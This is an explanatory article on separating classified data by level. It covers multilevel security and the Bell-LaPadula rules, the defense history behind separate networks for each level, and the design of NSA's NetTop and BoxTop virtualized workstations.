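# Separate Networks and Virtualized Workstations for Data at Different Security Levels

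## What is a multiple single level system?

A multiple single level (MSL) system is a set of computing environments used side by side, each restricted to data at one sensitivity level. The environments can be separate computers on separate networks, or virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer that each run their own operating system, on one physical machine. Multilevel security (MLS) is the more ambitious alternative, in which one system holds data at several levels and enforces who may read and write each item. US defense and intelligence agencies have researched MLS extensively but kept most of their classified data on separate single-level systems.

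### Levels, clearances and need to know

The US government grades information by the damage that its disclosure could do. The security levels, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is the government's formal decision, after investigating a person individually, that they may see data up to a given level. Rooms and machines also have a maximum level, and Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), an overview on a computer security website, calls this maximum the "clearance level" of a person, device or place.

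People with a clearance may read only the classified material their work requires, a rule called "need to know". Cryptosmith gives the example of Janet, who holds a Secret clearance to work on a cryptographic device. She may read the Secret papers on that device, but her clearance does not entitle her to read Secret papers on spy satellites or other cryptographic projects.

Agencies also add markings, or compartments, that further restrict who may see the data. A level is then a pair (g, C), where g is the grade and C is a set of compartments. One level (g₁, C₁) dominates another (g₂, C₂) when g₁ ≥ g₂ and C₁ contains everything in C₂. Some levels can therefore no longer be ranked against each other. For example, if Ace and Bar are compartments, neither Secret Ace nor Secret Bar dominates the other, so a program running at one cannot read files at the other. Top Secret with both compartments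 dominates both.

### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s David Bell and Len LaPadula turned the paper rules into rules for a computer. In their model every program and every file carries a level L, and the system checks two conditions:

- A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file). This is "no read up".
- A program may write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file). This is "no write down".

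The first condition is the old clearance rule. The second exists because programs do not always do what their user wants. Suppose an attacker with a Confidential clearance writes a document containing a macro, a small program that the word processor runs when it opens the file, and asks a colleague with a Top Secret clearance to read the document. On an ordinary system the macro runs with the colleague's permissions, so it can copy her Top Secret files into a folder that the attacker can read.

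The two rules stop the macro from leaking her files at either level. If her word processor runs at Top Secret, the macro can read her files but cannot write them into a Confidential folder. If it runs at Confidential, the macro can write to that folder but cannot read her Top Secret files. Nobody on the system, including administrators, can switch the rules off.

The second rule also blocks legitimate work. Karger (2005), in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors*, describes an intelligence analyst who learns from a spy's report that the enemy will attack at dawn. The defenders need the warning but must not learn who the spy is. An MLS system therefore needs a trusted way to redact a document and lower its level, outside the two rules. Cryptosmith calls the Bell-LaPadula model irrelevant for some important defense applications because they have to write data to a lower level.

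### System high and multilevel operation

A computer that holds several levels can do without these rules if everyone who can access it is cleared for everything on it. This is called system high operation, and the whole computer or network runs at the level of its most sensitive data. *System high mode*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, requires every user to have a clearance and formal approval for all the information in the system, and a need to know for some of it. According to the entry, the term is on a list for deletion. Karger's example is SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network, which stores information marked anywhere from Unclassified to Secret and requires every user to have at least a Secret clearance. Ordinary file permissions enforce need to know, and background checks and locked doors provide the remaining protection.

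A system is multilevel when some users lack clearance, formal approval or need to know for some of its data. *Multilevel Security in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 1995) gives two examples. In the first, a machine holds Secret and Top Secret data, and some of its users have only a Secret clearance. In the second, every direct user has a Top Secret clearance, but the system is still multilevel because it can release Secret data to a network of Secret users. SIPRNet is not multilevel by this definition, even though its data carry a mixture of markings.

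System high operation creates paperwork, because everything on the system, even a file that was Unclassified when its author typed it, needs protection at the top level until somebody reviews it and takes it off. But the software requirements are much lower. Karger describes the old evaluation practice under the Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, which rated systems from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). System high machines typically had a rating of B1 or below, while true multilevel operation called for B3 or higher.

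### The two designs side by side

NIST's glossary entry *multi-level security (MLS)* describes a system that processes information of different classifications, admits users with different clearances, and denies access to those who lack authorization. Karger points out that the most basic aim, keeping secrets from people without the clearance, does not require such a system. An organization can put each level on its own computers and control physical access to them, which is the physical form of a multiple single level (MSL) system.

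The name came later, from the National Security Agency (NSA). Its researchers built NetTop, a workstation that runs a virtual machine for each network its user needs. According to Meushaw and Simard, in *NetTop Eight Years Later* (2008), people kept confusing this design with MLS, in which a single environment protects data of several levels, so the researchers coined "Multiple Single Level". The first published description of NetTop, in NSA's *Tech Trend Notes* (2000), uses "Multiple (single) Security Level".

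Meushaw and Simard draw the two designs side by side, each with three workstations and three networks. The designs differ in the inline encryptor, a separate device or virtual machine that encrypts all traffic between a computer and a network. In the MLS drawing, one encryptor serves all three workstations, so it handles data and keys of several levels and must never mix them up. The MSL design needs three encryptors, but each handles only one level and can be simpler.

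The components inside an MSL environment do not need to distinguish between security levels. A Secret network, for example, can run an unmodified copy of Windows. An administrator can set it to print SECRET at the top of every page, but Windows processes the word as ordinary text.

### One paragraph, two systems

An analyst with a Secret clearance is writing a Secret report and wants to add a paragraph from an Unclassified file.

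On an MLS system she logs in at Secret, so her word processor runs at Secret. The system lets her open the Unclassified file, which is a read down, and save the copied paragraph in her report, which is a write at her own level. There is only one copy of the Unclassified file, so she will see any correction its owner makes. If she spots a typing error in it, she cannot fix it from this session, because the system checks only levels and blocks a write down whatever its content. She has to open a session at Unclassified first.

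On a multiple single level (MSL) system, a user writing a report in the Secret environment may want to include a paragraph from a file in the Unclassified one. The file does not appear in any folder that her Secret word processor can open, so the system has no request to refuse. She can read the paragraph on one screen and retype it on the other, or someone can carry it across on a disk, which is called "sneakernet". A guard, a transfer system that inspects data and passes only what its rules allow, can also move it for her. The Secret network may already have its own copy of the file, but that copy may be out of date.

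Karger considers the copies unacceptable. They take up storage, and every change to the original has to reach all of them, even though the machines must not share a network. Most network protocols send acknowledgements back to the sender, and an acknowledgement from a high machine to a low one is a write down. The Department of Defense had listed much the same problems ten years earlier: copies become inconsistent, and low-level information ends up over-classified because it is stored on a high-level system.

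Karger also predicted that NetTop users would want to move data between its environments almost at once, and would be very frustrated when they couldn't. He based this on his years of building and supporting MLS systems, not on a survey, and his employer, IBM, sold a hypervisor that does share data between virtual machines. But NSA's own article also lists moving data across isolated networks among the things the agency's customers need to do every day.

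### Virtual machines and hypervisors

A hypervisor, called a virtual machine monitor in older texts, is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. It gives each virtual machine a share of the real memory and processor time, and typically uses an ordinary file as the machine's disk. When the operating system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, tries to use the hardware, the hypervisor takes over and carries out the operation on the resources it has set aside for that guest. A hostile program that takes full control of the guest controls only that virtual machine, and must also find a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to get any further.

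IBM invented the technique in the mid-1960s. According to NSA, it was attractive on mainframes because old software could keep running under an old operating system in one virtual machine while newer programs ran under a newer system in another.

A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, while a type 2 hypervisor runs on top of a host operating system, as VMware did on Linux in the first NetTop. NSA's researchers preferred type 2 because PC hardware changes constantly. A type 1 hypervisor has to keep up with every change, whereas a host operating system already does that work. The drawback of type 2 is that every virtual machine runs on top of the host.

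Karger instead classifies hypervisors by what they let virtual machines share. A pure isolation hypervisor, such as NetTop, divides up processor time and memory and shares nothing else. A sharing hypervisor can offer a common file store in which a Secret machine can only read Unclassified files, while an Unclassified machine can also change them. The analyst could open her paragraph directly on a sharing hypervisor. But the hypervisor would then be comparing levels and applying the Bell-LaPadula rules to whole virtual machines, so it would itself be an MLS system, running beneath the guest operating systems.

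### What has to work correctly

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Anything outside it can fail or be compromised without mixing data from different levels.

| Design | What keeps levels apart | What can turn hostile without mixing them |
|---|---|---|
| MLS operating system | Hardware, firmware, the system's kernel, every program with the power to lower a file's level | Ordinary applications |
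| Separate computers | Locked rooms, cabling, the people who connect the machines | All software on any one machine |
| Type 1 hypervisor | Hardware, firmware, the hypervisor, any driver with unrestricted access to memory | Guest operating systems and their applications |
| Type 2 hypervisor | The same, plus the host operating system | Guest operating systems and their applications |

Drivers are part of the trusted computing base because, in most computers when Karger wrote, devices such as disks and network cards addressed main memory directly. Anyone who controlled such a device could reach the memory of any virtual machine. An I/O memory management unit, which was then starting to become common, restricts each device to the memory assigned to it, so most drivers no longer need to be trusted.

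How much to trust a type 2 design was disputed from early on. The article in *Tech Trend Notes* has "High Assurance Applications" in its title, and Karger called the label quite inaccurate. By convention, he wrote, high assurance means EAL6 or above on the scale of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Ordinary Linux had reached EAL3, and SELinux, NSA's hardened version, which NetTop used as its host, had never been evaluated. Meushaw and Simard reported in 2008 that SELinux had since reached EAL4+, level with most host systems in approved products of this kind but still well below the EAL6 threshold Karger cited. They also stressed that the NetTop host ran no application except VMware and that no network connection could reach it. These restrictions remove some ways to attack the host, but they don't reduce the amount of code that must be trusted.

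MSL still enforces levels, but in the layer below the virtual machines. No virtual machine compares Secret with Unclassified, but an administrator must attach each machine to the right network, and the hypervisor must maintain that arrangement. The hypervisor's rule is simpler than Bell and LaPadula's, since nothing may cross between levels. The physical computer, though, has both levels in its memory and on its disk. Meushaw and Simard write that the environments originally intended for NetTop admitted only users with clearance for the highest network connected to it. That is a system high rule for users, on a machine connected to networks of different levels, which comes close to the Department of Defense's less obvious case of multilevel operation.

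The user also has to do some of the enforcement, by knowing which window belongs to which network. In 2000, NSA's list of unfinished work on NetTop included window labels that could not be spoofed. If an analyst types a Secret sentence into the Unclassified window, she has written Secret data down to a lower level, and the hypervisor will deliver her keystrokes like any others.

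## Why did defense agencies build a separate network for each level?

By the 1990s a second PC cost less than a multilevel system and ran the software people wanted, so defense agencies bought second PCs instead. Few of them seem to have planned to end up with separate networks. Cryptosmith attributes this outcome to the combination of existing military security rules and the office networks then on the market. Many organizations first saw separate networks as a way to postpone the multilevel problem.

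### When computers were too expensive to duplicate

In the 1960s and 1970s, few defense organizations could afford a computer for each security level. Some bought a separate machine for highly classified work to avoid the risk of a leak. The rest had to use the same computer for several levels, which multilevel security (MLS) was meant to make safe. In 1974 Karger and Schell repeated a claim that MLS could save the US Air Force $100 million a year.

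The government then tried to create a market for trusted computers. The National Computer Security Center opened in 1981 and evaluated commercial products against the Orange Book. One aim was to make accreditation cheaper. An agency with a custom multilevel system had to pay specialists to review the design and often the source code, at a cost it could not predict. If it bought an evaluated product instead, the specialists could rely on the evaluation and concentrate on how the site had configured the product.

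### Few vendors built high-assurance products

Honeywell's SCOMP, one of the first products to go through evaluation, earned A1, the rating that required a mathematical proof of the design. Very few other vendors sought that rating. One project estimated that the extra work for high assurance added 26% to its labor hours, and such added work could delay a commercial product enough to make it fail.

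Most vendors aimed for lower ratings. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Academies report, describes a market that had grown slowly but was starting to grow faster, as more vendors sold systems with mandatory access control, meaning rules like Bell and LaPadula's that users cannot switch off. Many of these were existing products that vendors had adapted to reach B1, the lowest rating with multilevel features. The government called for higher ratings when there was a wider gap between a system's most sensitive data and its least-cleared user, so B1 products suited only the narrower gaps. The government ended Orange Book evaluations in 2000. According to Cryptosmith, no commercial vendor had made MLS part of a standard product by 2005.

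Even the approved products had covert channels, which are ways for one program to signal to another through the memory, disk or processor they share. Suppose a Top Secret program varies how much memory it uses, and a Secret program can see how much is left. If the Secret program can distinguish 256 amounts, each reading carries one byte. At 100 readings a second, a one-megabyte document would get across in under three hours, without any program opening a file it shouldn't. Developers found it almost impossible to remove every covert channel, so the evaluators accepted products with known channels, provided the developer had measured them and offered ways to limit the damage. Two computers that share no hardware and no cable don't have this particular problem.

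The Bell-LaPadula rules also did not stop viruses. In 1984 the researcher Fred Cohen put a virus into the Unclassified level of a system that enforced the rules, and it spread rapidly to every level. The virus could spread upward without any bug in the system because the rules let a Top Secret user run an Unclassified program. Viruses can also reach separate networks, but only when someone carries an infected file up from a lower level.

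Users also needed to lower the security level of documents, so sites installed privileged programs that bypassed the rules. These programs made it hard to justify the cost of proving that the rules worked.

### Windows and the small government market

Microsoft never built multilevel security (MLS) into Windows and had little reason to, since almost no customers besides defense agencies would pay for it. Companies occasionally tried multilevel systems to protect their own secrets but usually gave up because of the cost. Defense agencies wanted MLS more because a company can generally recover from a leak by spending money, while a military service may not learn that an enemy has its secrets until a battle goes wrong.

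NSA tried to raise the security of commercial products, but Meushaw and Simard write that the government market was far too small to influence successful vendors. In 2000 NSA said that technology had once moved from government to industry and then into homes, but that this flow had reversed and staff often had more sophisticated equipment at home than at work.

Other developers tried to run Microsoft applications on top of high-assurance operating systems such as Trusted Solaris, a multilevel version of Unix. Meushaw and Simard judge that none of these products had acceptable performance and usability. They say the same of a high-assurance thin client that NSA developed itself. A thin client is a terminal that shows sessions running on a server.

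Separate networks avoided all of this, because computers running at system high need only ordinary file permissions. Windows had file permissions, and versions of it had earned C2, the Orange Book rating for an ordinary multi-user system. An agency could buy the same PCs and applications as any office, connect them to a network at one level, and stay within the rules. To put two levels on the same PC, the agency would have needed an operating system that Microsoft did not sell.

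### MISSI, Fortezza and the 1999 warning

NSA's best-known attempt to strengthen ordinary PCs was the Multilevel Information System Security Initiative (MISSI). Its main product was Fortezza, an encryption card that plugged into the computer. Users would keep their commercial machines and software, and the card would supply the part that needed high assurance. The card could protect a message crossing a network, but the user still had to trust Windows, which held the readable text as it was typed.

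Meushaw and Simard call the effort valiant but say it failed on cost, convenience and interoperability. They conclude that users would not pay extra for assurance. They give no sales figures, and they had an interest in this conclusion because they invented NetTop as another solution to the same problem. In NSA's 2000 article, they add that government-built security products often did not work with standard commercial ones, but this is not independent confirmation.

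Cryptosmith's account suggests a narrower failure. It lists MISSI among several NSA programs of the 1980s and 1990s that developed encryption for multilevel data. In 2005, the Defense Department's secure mail system was still using an e-mail encryption protocol from these programs. But the programs did not make desktop PCs suitable for holding data at several levels.

In the summer of 1999, NSA's Advisory Board reviewed the agency's strategy for commercial products and warned that protection of the government's most sensitive systems was getting worse. Those systems relied mostly on commercial technology, which could not provide the security they needed, and the government did not buy enough of it to make vendors improve it. NSA had meanwhile moved research money from protecting systems to detecting and responding to attacks.

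Robinson, in *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation*, also described a "patchwork" of commercial security products that the Defense Department had hurriedly put on its computers and networks. He reported that the military services and defense agencies would soon be able to buy only products that had passed tests in specified laboratories.

The board accepted that users had chosen functionality over security, and asked NSA for a way to use commercial technology safely in sensitive work within a year. It did not ask NSA to revive the old high-assurance products. The result was NetTop. The warning also applied to the separate networks, since a PC on a Secret network ran the same Windows as a PC on an Unclassified one. Separation made the Secret PC harder for an outsider to reach, but anything that did reach it could exploit the same weaknesses.

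### One PC, one cable, one level

The Defense Department runs three main networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic. It grew out of MILNET, which the department split off in 1983 from the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet. SIPRNet carries data up to Secret, and the State Department and some close allies also use it. JWICS carries Top Secret data. Military operations with other countries require more networks, because each coalition needs one that its members can share.

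An analyst who works on all three main networks needs three PCs, three network sockets and three accounts. An office of 100 such analysts needs 300 PCs and 300 cable runs, where a single multilevel network would need 100 of each. A switch that connects one keyboard and screen to several computers can free some desk space, but it doesn't reduce the number of computers. Every patch and new application version has to be installed separately on each network, and each network needs administrators with clearance for its level.

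NSA's customers complained in 2000 that their workspaces were cluttered with equipment for networks of different sensitivity, and that managing the networks was getting more expensive and complicated as budgets shrank. According to Meushaw and Simard, many analysts had no Internet access at their desks because a new wired connection cost too much. After the attacks of September 2001, the equipment for reaching the various coalition networks strained the space and power available at US Central Command's headquarters in Tampa.

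### Cleaning one computer and using it again

An older approach, called periods processing, required fewer machines. Groups that shared a mainframe sometimes took turns, with Secret work at one time of day and Top Secret work at another. It was difficult to make sure that no Top Secret data remained in memory or on the operating system's disk for the next users to find.

The same procedure works on a PC. An analyst who wants to move from the Secret network to the Unclassified one goes through these steps:

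1. She saves her work and shuts the computer down, so that its memory loses its contents.
2. She takes out the Secret disk and locks it away. If the disk is fixed, she has to erase it.
3. She moves the computer from the Secret cable to the Unclassified one.
4. She starts it from a disk that has only ever held Unclassified data.

To go back, she repeats the steps in reverse. If each change takes ten minutes and she checks her unclassified mail three times a day, she makes six changes and loses an hour of her working day. She also cannot see both levels at once, so she doesn't see a message that arrives on one network until she reconnects to it.

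Few agencies adopted the method for office work because it saved only PCs, which were becoming cheap, and each network still needed its own cables, servers and administrators. Inserting the wrong disk would also put Secret files on a computer with an Unclassified connection. The Navy had a similar problem with storage on its ships, where crews swapped devices when the classification of the work changed. An award abstract republished by Inknowvation, a website on small-business research, describes the procedure as time-consuming and error-prone. The Navy was paying a contractor to design multilevel storage that would make the swaps unnecessary.

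### Storing the same file three times

Separate networks also multiply storage, because people working at a high level often need their own copies of data from lower levels.

Suppose an agency has 10 TB of Unclassified data, 4 TB of Secret data and 1 TB of Top Secret data. One multilevel system would store 15 TB. If each higher network keeps a copy of everything below it, the agency needs 39 TB:

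| Network | Unclassified data | Secret data | Top Secret data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 10 TB | none | none | 10 TB |
| Secret | 10 TB | 4 TB | none | 14 TB |
| Top Secret | 10 TB | 4 TB | 1 TB | 15 TB |
| All three | 30 TB | 8 TB | 1 TB | 39 TB |

In general, if there are n levels and level i, counting from the lowest, holds dᵢ of data, the separate networks store the sum of (n − i + 1) × dᵢ. Here that is 3 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 39 TB. Each terabyte at the lowest level adds the most to the total because every network above it keeps a copy. If the agency had 1 TB of Unclassified data and 10 TB of Top Secret data instead, the networks would store 21 TB, while a multilevel system would still store 15 TB.

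Copying everything is the extreme case. The copies make up 24 of the 39 TB, so an agency that copies only a quarter of the lower-level data upward needs 15 + 6 = 21 TB. But someone then has to decide what to copy, and analysts will sometimes need a file that nobody copied.

The agency also has to keep the copies current. If 1% of the data at each level changes every day, it has to copy 100 GB of Unclassified changes to each of two networks and 40 GB of Secret changes to one. That is 240 GB a day, even though only 150 GB of data has changed. Backups add to the total because each network has to back up its own copies.

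Some sites keep separate storage for each level, though the amount of duplication varies with what the higher network needs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has one tape library for unclassified data and another for classified data, and describes replacing them as two jobs. The new unclassified library, the smaller of the two, had been running for more than six months by early 2020, when staff turned to the larger and more complex classified one.

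Some agencies have wanted to merge their storage again. The Navy's planned system would have put a multilevel server in front of ordinary storage servers to control every request for data. The abstract lists simpler backups and savings in power, air conditioning, weight and space on board. InsideHPC's *Seagate ClusterStor Secure Data Appliance* (2015) advertises a file system that holds data at several levels and replaces "multiple previously isolated systems". This is marketing material, so it is evidence that a vendor saw demand, but not that many agencies bought the product.

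### Did separate networks replace multilevel systems?

Cryptosmith reports that most defense and intelligence organizations chose several networks, each dedicated to one level, and calls the absence of MLS from ordinary desktops the most visible failure of MLS. Meushaw and Simard, writing from inside NSA, say that high-assurance products were often developed but not widely used. *PitBull and SELinux Mandatory Access Control Systems* (Caviggia, 2018), a presentation by an engineer at the research organization MITRE, adds that the intelligence agencies' former accreditation rules treated most systems as system high. None of these sources counts systems, so the evidence supports "most" but not a percentage.

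Few desks had a multilevel system before agencies built separate networks. According to the National Academies, most commercial computers on the market in 1980 had no security features at all. The separate networks mainly replaced a plan to build multilevel systems, along with the shared mainframes that had made the plan attractive.

Intelligence agencies had reason to keep trying because they restrict data by compartment as well as by grade. With k compartments, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations at each grade, so ten compartments would give 1,024 possible levels at Top Secret alone. Most would never occur, but even a small fraction would be too many to give each its own network. Analysts also routinely combine material from different compartments, and the resulting document can belong to a combination none of its sources had.

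For these users, the Defense Intelligence Agency sponsored the Compartmented Mode Workstation in the early 1990s. This desktop computer could handle several levels and compartments at once. Some intelligence sites also ran labeled networks. Only people with Top Secret clearances and special background checks could get near the cables. To keep compartments separate, each message carried a label, and the network interface in each computer compared it with what that computer was allowed to receive.

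One of the workstation products survives as PitBull, a multilevel operating system that General Dynamics sells. Its first commercial customer was the bank Credit Suisse, in 1997, so a private market existed, though it was small. When Caviggia wrote, agencies could also buy STOP, the descendant of Honeywell's SCOMP, or use the multilevel features of SELinux. Most new cross-domain solutions, the approved systems that connect networks of different levels, ran on Linux with either PitBull or SELinux. In 2005, Cryptosmith had already called guards and trusted servers the main successes of MLS. Agencies that moved each level onto its own network therefore still needed multilevel software to connect them.

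Caviggia's description of MLS software helps explain why it did better in guards than on desktops. He calls MLS extremely difficult to implement and says it takes specialized training and a lot of time and money. SELinux policies can run to more than 30,000 source rules, and changes need specialist review. A small team can write and check a policy for a guard, because a guard does one job and rarely changes. An office PC runs dozens of applications, many of which its users want to update or replace. SELinux's multilevel policy also did not support X-Windows, the standard graphical display system on Linux, so a machine using that policy could run as a server but not as an ordinary desktop.

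## How did NetTop put several networks on one computer?

NetTop replaced each machine an analyst would otherwise need, including the encryptor and the router, with a virtual machine (VM) on one PC. Users worked in ordinary Windows and never had to deal with SELinux, which ran underneath as the host.

### A laptop for working away from the office

The first version of NetTop was meant to let staff connect to a secure computer over the Internet, a narrower purpose than replacing several PCs on a desk. NSA already offered a laptop with an encrypting modem that let staff dial in remotely, and many customers wanted to do the same over the Internet. Engineers knew how to do this with a separate workstation, inline encryptor and sometimes a router that filters traffic, but that equipment was expensive and cumbersome for travellers.

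NSA put all three on one laptop with a 500 MHz Pentium III processor and 384 MB of memory. The laptop ran Red Hat Linux 6.2 as the host, VMware on top of Linux, and three VMs on top of VMware:

- Windows NT, where the user worked
- a Linux machine that encrypted traffic with IPSec, a standard for protecting Internet traffic packet by packet
- a Linux machine that acted as a filtering router, which passes or drops packets according to a list of rules

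VMware could also imitate Ethernet hubs, the boxes that join computers on an office network. NSA used two of them to connect the VMs in a line:

Windows NT – hub A – encryptor – hub B – filtering router – Internet

The encryptor has a network card on each hub, but Windows has only one, on hub A. The designers assumed that a hostile program might take over Windows, so the rest of the system had to contain it.

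### Following one packet

Suppose the user opens a report on a server inside a secure enclave, a protected network at the agency. Sugerman, Venkitachalam and Lim (2001), in *Virtualizing I/O Devices on VMware Workstation's Hosted Virtual Machine Monitor*, describe what VMware does with each packet that a VM sends. In NetTop the request travels as follows:

1. Windows builds a packet with the server's address and passes it to its network card. The card is a software imitation, so VMware intercepts the operation and hands it to a VMware program running on the Linux host.
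2. That program gives the packet to a VMware driver inside the host's kernel. The driver implements the virtual hubs, and it delivers the packet to hub A.
3. The encryptor receives the packet from hub A and encrypts all of it, including the server's address. It puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the enclave's own encryptor, and sends that out on hub B.
4. The router checks the new packet against its rules and sends it to the Internet over the laptop's connection.
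5. The enclave's encryptor decrypts the original packet and forwards it to the server.

The reply takes the same path in reverse.

This extra handling takes processor time. On a 733 MHz PC, Sugerman and colleagues measured about 32 microseconds for the instruction that launches one packet onto a real network. Three such launches, one for each VM, would take about 0.1 milliseconds. A full-size packet of 1,500 bytes takes 12 milliseconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second line, so at that speed a user would not notice the delay. NSA reported that the prototype easily kept up with a cable modem. An office network is more demanding, and on a 100-megabit Ethernet the processor of the 733 MHz PC was the bottleneck until Sugerman and colleagues optimized VMware.

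### Why Windows can't bypass the encryptor

The cheaper alternative was to install IPSec inside Windows. Meushaw and Simard point out that this encryptor can be no more trustworthy than Windows. A hostile program that controls Windows can skip the encryption by passing packets directly to the network software. It can also look for the keys, which are in Windows' memory.

In NetTop the keys are in another VM, and hub A leads only to the encryptor. If the hostile program tries to send a Secret file to an attacker's server on the Internet, the encryptor wraps each packet and sends it to the enclave, whatever address the program wrote on it. If the enclave blocks outside traffic, the file gets no further.

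But NSA also allowed for enclaves that give their users Internet access. The file could then leave through the enclave's own connection, as it could from a PC inside the building, unless the enclave's firewall stopped it. The encryptor prevents people on the Internet from reading the traffic between the laptop and the enclave, but it doesn't check whether the user, or a program acting as the user, should be sending a particular file.

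The hostile program can still send malformed packets to the encryptor to try to trigger a bug. To make this harder, NSA planned to run a much reduced version of its hardened Linux in the encryptor and router, with a security policy for each. The program can also try to break out of its VM through a flaw in VMware. Finally, it can vary the size and timing of its packets to signal to someone watching the encrypted traffic, and a separate hardware encryptor would not necessarily stop that either.

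Keeping the encryptor in its own VM also made the system easier to change. NSA built versions with Ethernet, modem and wireless connections without modifying the encryptor. One of them, ClarifyMind, was a wireless laptop for analysts who had no Internet access at their desks.

### One shared line or one card per network

For the second prototype, NSA added another Windows NT machine and connected it directly to the router. The user could browse the Internet in one window and work in the enclave in the other. The laptop's 384 MB of memory was enough for the Linux host and four VMs, though NSA noticed that performance fell as it added more VMs.

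NSA's patent, *Device for and method of secure computing using virtual machines*, by Meushaw, Schneider and colleagues, extends this layout to any number of networks. Each sensitive VM has its own encryption VM, and all of them connect to one router. A user who needs s sensitive networks and u non-sensitive ones therefore needs 2s + u + 1 VMs. The second prototype had one of each, so it needed 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A computer for Secret, Top Secret and the Internet needs 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. All the traffic can share one cable, and a hostile program that takes over the router finds only encrypted packets from the sensitive side.

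In the second layout, the computer has a separate network card for each network, and VMware connects each VM to one card. Three networks need three VMs and no encryptors, because the networks outside the computer are already physically separate. Meushaw and Simard call this a "virtual KVM switch", after the switches that let several PCs share one keyboard and screen. This layout suits a building that already has a cable for each level. It reduces the number of PCs on a desk but still needs all the cables.

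If a technician swaps the Secret and Unclassified cables on a computer with two network cards, the Secret VM sends readable traffic onto the Unclassified network. In the shared-line layout, Secret traffic is encrypted before it leaves the computer, so plugging the cable into the wrong socket does not expose it.

*NetTop for Data Privacy through Secure Desktops* (Wanner, 2004) shows both layouts, but its shared-line version has no separate VM for encryption. If an administrator installed the encryption software in the sensitive Windows VM instead, a hostile program there could bypass it, just as on an ordinary PC. Wanner also recommends a firewall inside each VM, with stricter rules for the sensitive one, and a separate login for each VM.

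### What the Linux host is allowed to do

Both layouts depend on the host, which handles every packet and holds the files that serve as the VMs' disks. NSA soon replaced Red Hat Linux with SELinux and restricted it in four ways.

First, the host has no user accounts. Users log in to their Windows machines, so an attacker has no host password to steal.

Second, the host runs no application except VMware, so nobody uses it to read mail or open documents, which is how viruses usually get in.

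Third, no one on the network can open a connection to the host. Wanner explains that the host doesn't need an Internet address because it only provides services to VMware. Each VM has its own address, and VMware's driver passes the VM's packets to and from the real network card. But the host's drivers still process every incoming packet, so a serious bug in one of them could let an attacker in.

NetTop uses SELinux to apply a mandatory policy to VMware itself. SELinux puts each running program in a "domain" and gives each file or device a "type". The policy lists what programs in each domain may do with each type. Loscocco and Smalley write in *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux* that such a policy can confine the damage from a malicious or flawed application. In NetTop, the confined application is VMware. If an attacker breaks out of a VM and takes over the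 VMware program that serves it, the attacker still has only the permissions the policy gives that program.

NSA wrote a policy specially for NetTop. CentOS, a project that distributes a free version of Linux, has a more general policy for VMware. It has separate types for administrative programs, the programs that users run, VMware's devices and its configuration files. It lets the system's startup scripts read the configuration files and add to them.

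The policy must separate the VMs from each other, as well as separating VMware from the rest of the host. OpenXT's *SELinux sVirt* (2013) describes a failure to do this in a later product that ran several VMs on one PC. The standard SELinux policy gave every copy of a program the same label, so an attacker who took over the process serving one VM could reach the files of another. On a NetTop with such a policy, an attacker who broke out of the Unclassified VM could reach the Secret VM's disk.

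The policy also cannot control all of VMware. According to Sugerman and colleagues, the part that runs the VMs' instructions has full privileges over the hardware, and other parts are drivers in the host's kernel. SELinux enforces its rules from that same kernel, so it cannot reliably restrict hostile code already running there.

These protections start only once Linux is running. Before that, the computer runs its BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. NSA called BIOS weaknesses the "Achilles' heel" of computer systems and wanted any high-assurance NetTop to include a trusted BIOS, which was still in development.

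### Lost laptops and temporary infections

The NetTop host encrypts the whole file system on the hard disk, including temporary files, to protect classified files if someone loses a laptop. To start the computer, the user inserts a floppy disk and types a PIN, which together let the machine decrypt and load its system files. The VMs run as if the disk were unencrypted, and no program inside them can switch the encryption off. NSA thought the encryption useful enough to justify a NetTop with only one user VM.

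Disk encryption protects the data on a computer that is switched off. While the computer is running, the host decrypts whatever files Windows requests, so a hostile program in Windows can read them too. Encryption also doesn't separate the security levels, because the same host decrypts the disks of both the Secret and the Unclassified virtual machines.

VMware can also discard every change to a VM's disk when the VM powers down. NSA suggested this for the encryptor and the router. Anything an attacker installs on the router then disappears at the next restart, and the attacker has to break in again. In the patent, Meushaw and colleagues extend the option to every VM and add that the repeated attempt might fail or expose the attacker. A Windows VM in this mode would also lose the user's new documents unless she saved them on a server. Even after a restart, the attacker keeps any files copied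 during the session.

### The dead man's switch

NSA's older security devices had gone through a detailed analysis of how they could fail. NetTop was too complex for that, since it combined a commercial PC, Linux, VMware and several guest operating systems. The designers decided instead to use equipment that did not depend on the PC to cut the network connection if something went wrong.

They connected a tiny separate computer, a Dallas Semiconductor TINI, to the encryptor. The TINI sent the encryptor a "ping", a short message that the receiver is meant to answer, and interrupted the Internet connection if no reply came. This resembles the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go of the handle.

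A successful ping shows that the encryptor is running and can answer messages, but not that it is encrypting anything. If a fault made the encryptor forward unencrypted packets while still answering pings, the switch would leave the connection open. NSA proposed more complex tests, including a challenge-response exchange with a server in the enclave.

In the patent, Meushaw and colleagues connect the checker to the output of every encryptor and of the router. If a VM malfunctions, the checker disconnects the router from the network. A checker in that position could in principle notice readable text coming out of an encryptor. The checker can be another VM or a separate device, but the inventors consider a separate device more secure. It is harder to tamper with and does not depend on the machines it checks.

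### BoxTop: a quarantine for suspicious files

NSA also used the design to separate trusted from untrusted material. Some analysts regularly handled documents, e-mails and media files that might contain viruses, and their managers required them to open these on a standalone computer. Moving files to it and cleaning it after each infection took so long that the analysts could not do their jobs properly.

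BoxTop put the standalone computer in a VM next to the analyst's normal one. To examine a suspicious attachment, the analyst sent it through a one-way "data pump" into this quarantine VM and opened it there. A virus in the attachment could ruin the quarantine VM, but no network connection led back out. Afterwards the analyst pushed a button and BoxTop restored the VM to a clean state.

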